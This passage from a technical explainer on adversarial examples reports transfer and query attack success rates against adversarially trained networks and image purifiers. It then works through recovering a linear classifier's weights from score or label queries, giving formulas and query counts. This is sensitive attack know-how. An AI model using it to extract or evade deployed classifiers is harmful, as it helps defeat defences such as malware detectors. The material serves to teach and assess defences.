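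Later forms of adversarial training work much better. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two networks of the same design, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled the ordinary network 90.1% of the time and the adversarially trained one 2.9% of the time. Against the adversarially trained network, none of the nine pure transfer attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time, and the most successful attack was Square, which queries the target, at 16%.

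In the same study, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified 35% of images correctly under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network that Guesmi and Shafique compared with DRIFT classified only 3% correctly under an attack of that type with the same budget. The test conditions differed, but DRIFT's advantage over adversarial training may be smaller than their comparison suggests.

The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images, as in the models that Awad and colleagues tested. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some of that accuracy. Djilani and colleagues tested such a combination, which ranked second among public defences against AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training, probably because the surrogates resembled its ordinary network.

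Attackers can also use robust surrogates. Against a Swin-L transformer, one of the best-defended networks, this raised the success rate of the GHOST attack from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of BASES, which combines surrogates with queries, from 1.3% to 12.6%. These rates are still low, but attackers can get this improvement easily because robust models are publicly available.

Wang and colleagues suggested in July 2026 that this is a general problem because robust models become sensitive to changes in the same parts of an image, so an attack that fools one can also fool the others. Their evidence includes the sensitivity maps described earlier, which mark each pixel value in an image as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive.

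The robust classifiers shared some weaknesses, but few attacks transferred between them. With a budget of 4/255, attacks crafted on one robust classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. The same attack with full access to the target (a white-box attack) succeeded 14–42% of the time, so transferred attacks achieved around a fifth of the white-box rate.

The overlap was greater between two models that answer questions about images. They differed only in their image encoders, both of which were adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Attacks crafted on the first model fooled the second 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for white-box attacks on the second, so replacing the first encoder with the second gives a defender almost no protection against this attack.

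The strongest evidence concerns purifiers, which try to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Some blur or compress the image, and others use a diffusion model to regenerate it. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them. Attacks that ignored the purifiers fooled the protected networks 16% of the time on average. When they crafted the attacks through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model, the average rose to 79% (range 58–96%). Some of these failures are ordinary errors, since the purifiers caused mistakes on 2–13% of unaltered images. The attacker also had the exact classifier behind the purifiers, which made the attack easier than a typical black-box attack.

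How well attacks transferred depended heavily on the surrogate. Attacks crafted with a simple blur as the surrogate almost always succeeded against other blurs, but succeeded against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, only 7% of the time. With the fast diffusion model as the surrogate, they succeeded against DiffPure 64% of the time. Switching randomly between purifiers would therefore add little protection against an attacker with a good surrogate.

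### Recovering the target itself

All of these defences depend on the surrogate differing from the target. An attacker who knows the function class and can query the target may be able to remove this difference by working out the target's parameters.

This is easy for a linear classifier that returns its score. With d features, the score g(x) = w·x + b has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each query gives one linear equation in them. The attacker first queries the input with every feature at zero, which returns b. They then set one feature at a time to 1:

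wᵢ = g(eᵢ) − g(0)

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For the earlier machine with weights (3, −4), the three queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 0, 3 and −4, which reveals everything.

The attacker can use any d + 1 inputs that don't all lie on one hyperplane, because the equations then have exactly one solution. With fewer queries, some hyperplane contains every input queried. Adding any multiple of that hyperplane's equation to the score wouldn't change the answers at those inputs, so many classifiers would still fit.

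For a digit image with 784 pixels, an attacker can recover a linear classifier with 785 queries. The same number is enough for a linear classifier of all ten digits if each query returns all ten scores. If the target returns a logistic probability p instead of a score, the attacker can convert it to a score with ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding the scores helps the defender only a little. With scores rounded to two decimal places, each recovered weight is wrong by at most 0.01, and the attacker can reduce this error by changing the features by more than 1.

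If the target returns only labels, the attacker can't learn the scale of the weights, but the attack doesn't depend on it. What the attacker needs is the position of the boundary, which they can find by measuring how far each feature has to move to flip the label. Suppose that from some input x₀, changing feature i alone by tᵢ reaches the boundary. Then g(x₀) + wᵢtᵢ = 0, so

wᵢ = −g(x₀)/tᵢ

The unknown g(x₀) is the same for every feature, so it only sets the scale of the weights. In the two-feature example, starting from (1, 0.5), the boundary is at t₁ = −1/3 and t₂ = 1/4, which gives weights in the ratio 3 to −4.

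The attacker finds each tᵢ by repeatedly halving an interval whose ends have different labels. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to within a millionth of the interval's length. For 784 pixels, that takes 15,680 queries, plus some to find which way to move each pixel. No method can use far fewer queries without prior knowledge of the weights, because a label gives at most one bit of information and specifying 784 numbers to 20 binary digits takes 15,680 bits.

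Returning only labels therefore means recovery takes about 20 times as many queries, but doesn't prevent it. If a query attack needs close to 1,000 queries per adversarial example, the upper end of NIST's typical range, recovering the classifier takes fewer queries in total once the attacker targets more than about 16 inputs. The attacker can then craft any number of examples without further queries.

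If a feature has a small weight, changing it alone may not reach the boundary within its permitted range. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting very close to the boundary, where every tᵢ is smaller. Yes-or-no features, as in the Android malware data, have no intermediate values to search, so the attacker can learn only which combinations of features flip the label. This may not determine the weights exactly.

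The same approach works for a kernel machine if the attacker knows the feature map and the map has finitely many dimensions, but it can require many more queries. The kernel (x·z)² on 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct features, so recovering the score takes 307,721 queries. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so no finite number of queries is enough for this approach. For that kernel, and for neural networks, attackers usually train an approximate surrogate on the target's outputs.

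If the attacker has an exact copy of a linear target, alignment is 1 and the distance between the two boundaries is zero, so defences that rely on differing from the surrogate offer no protection. A boundary far from the inputs still helps, because even an attacker with full access has to make a larger change to cross it.
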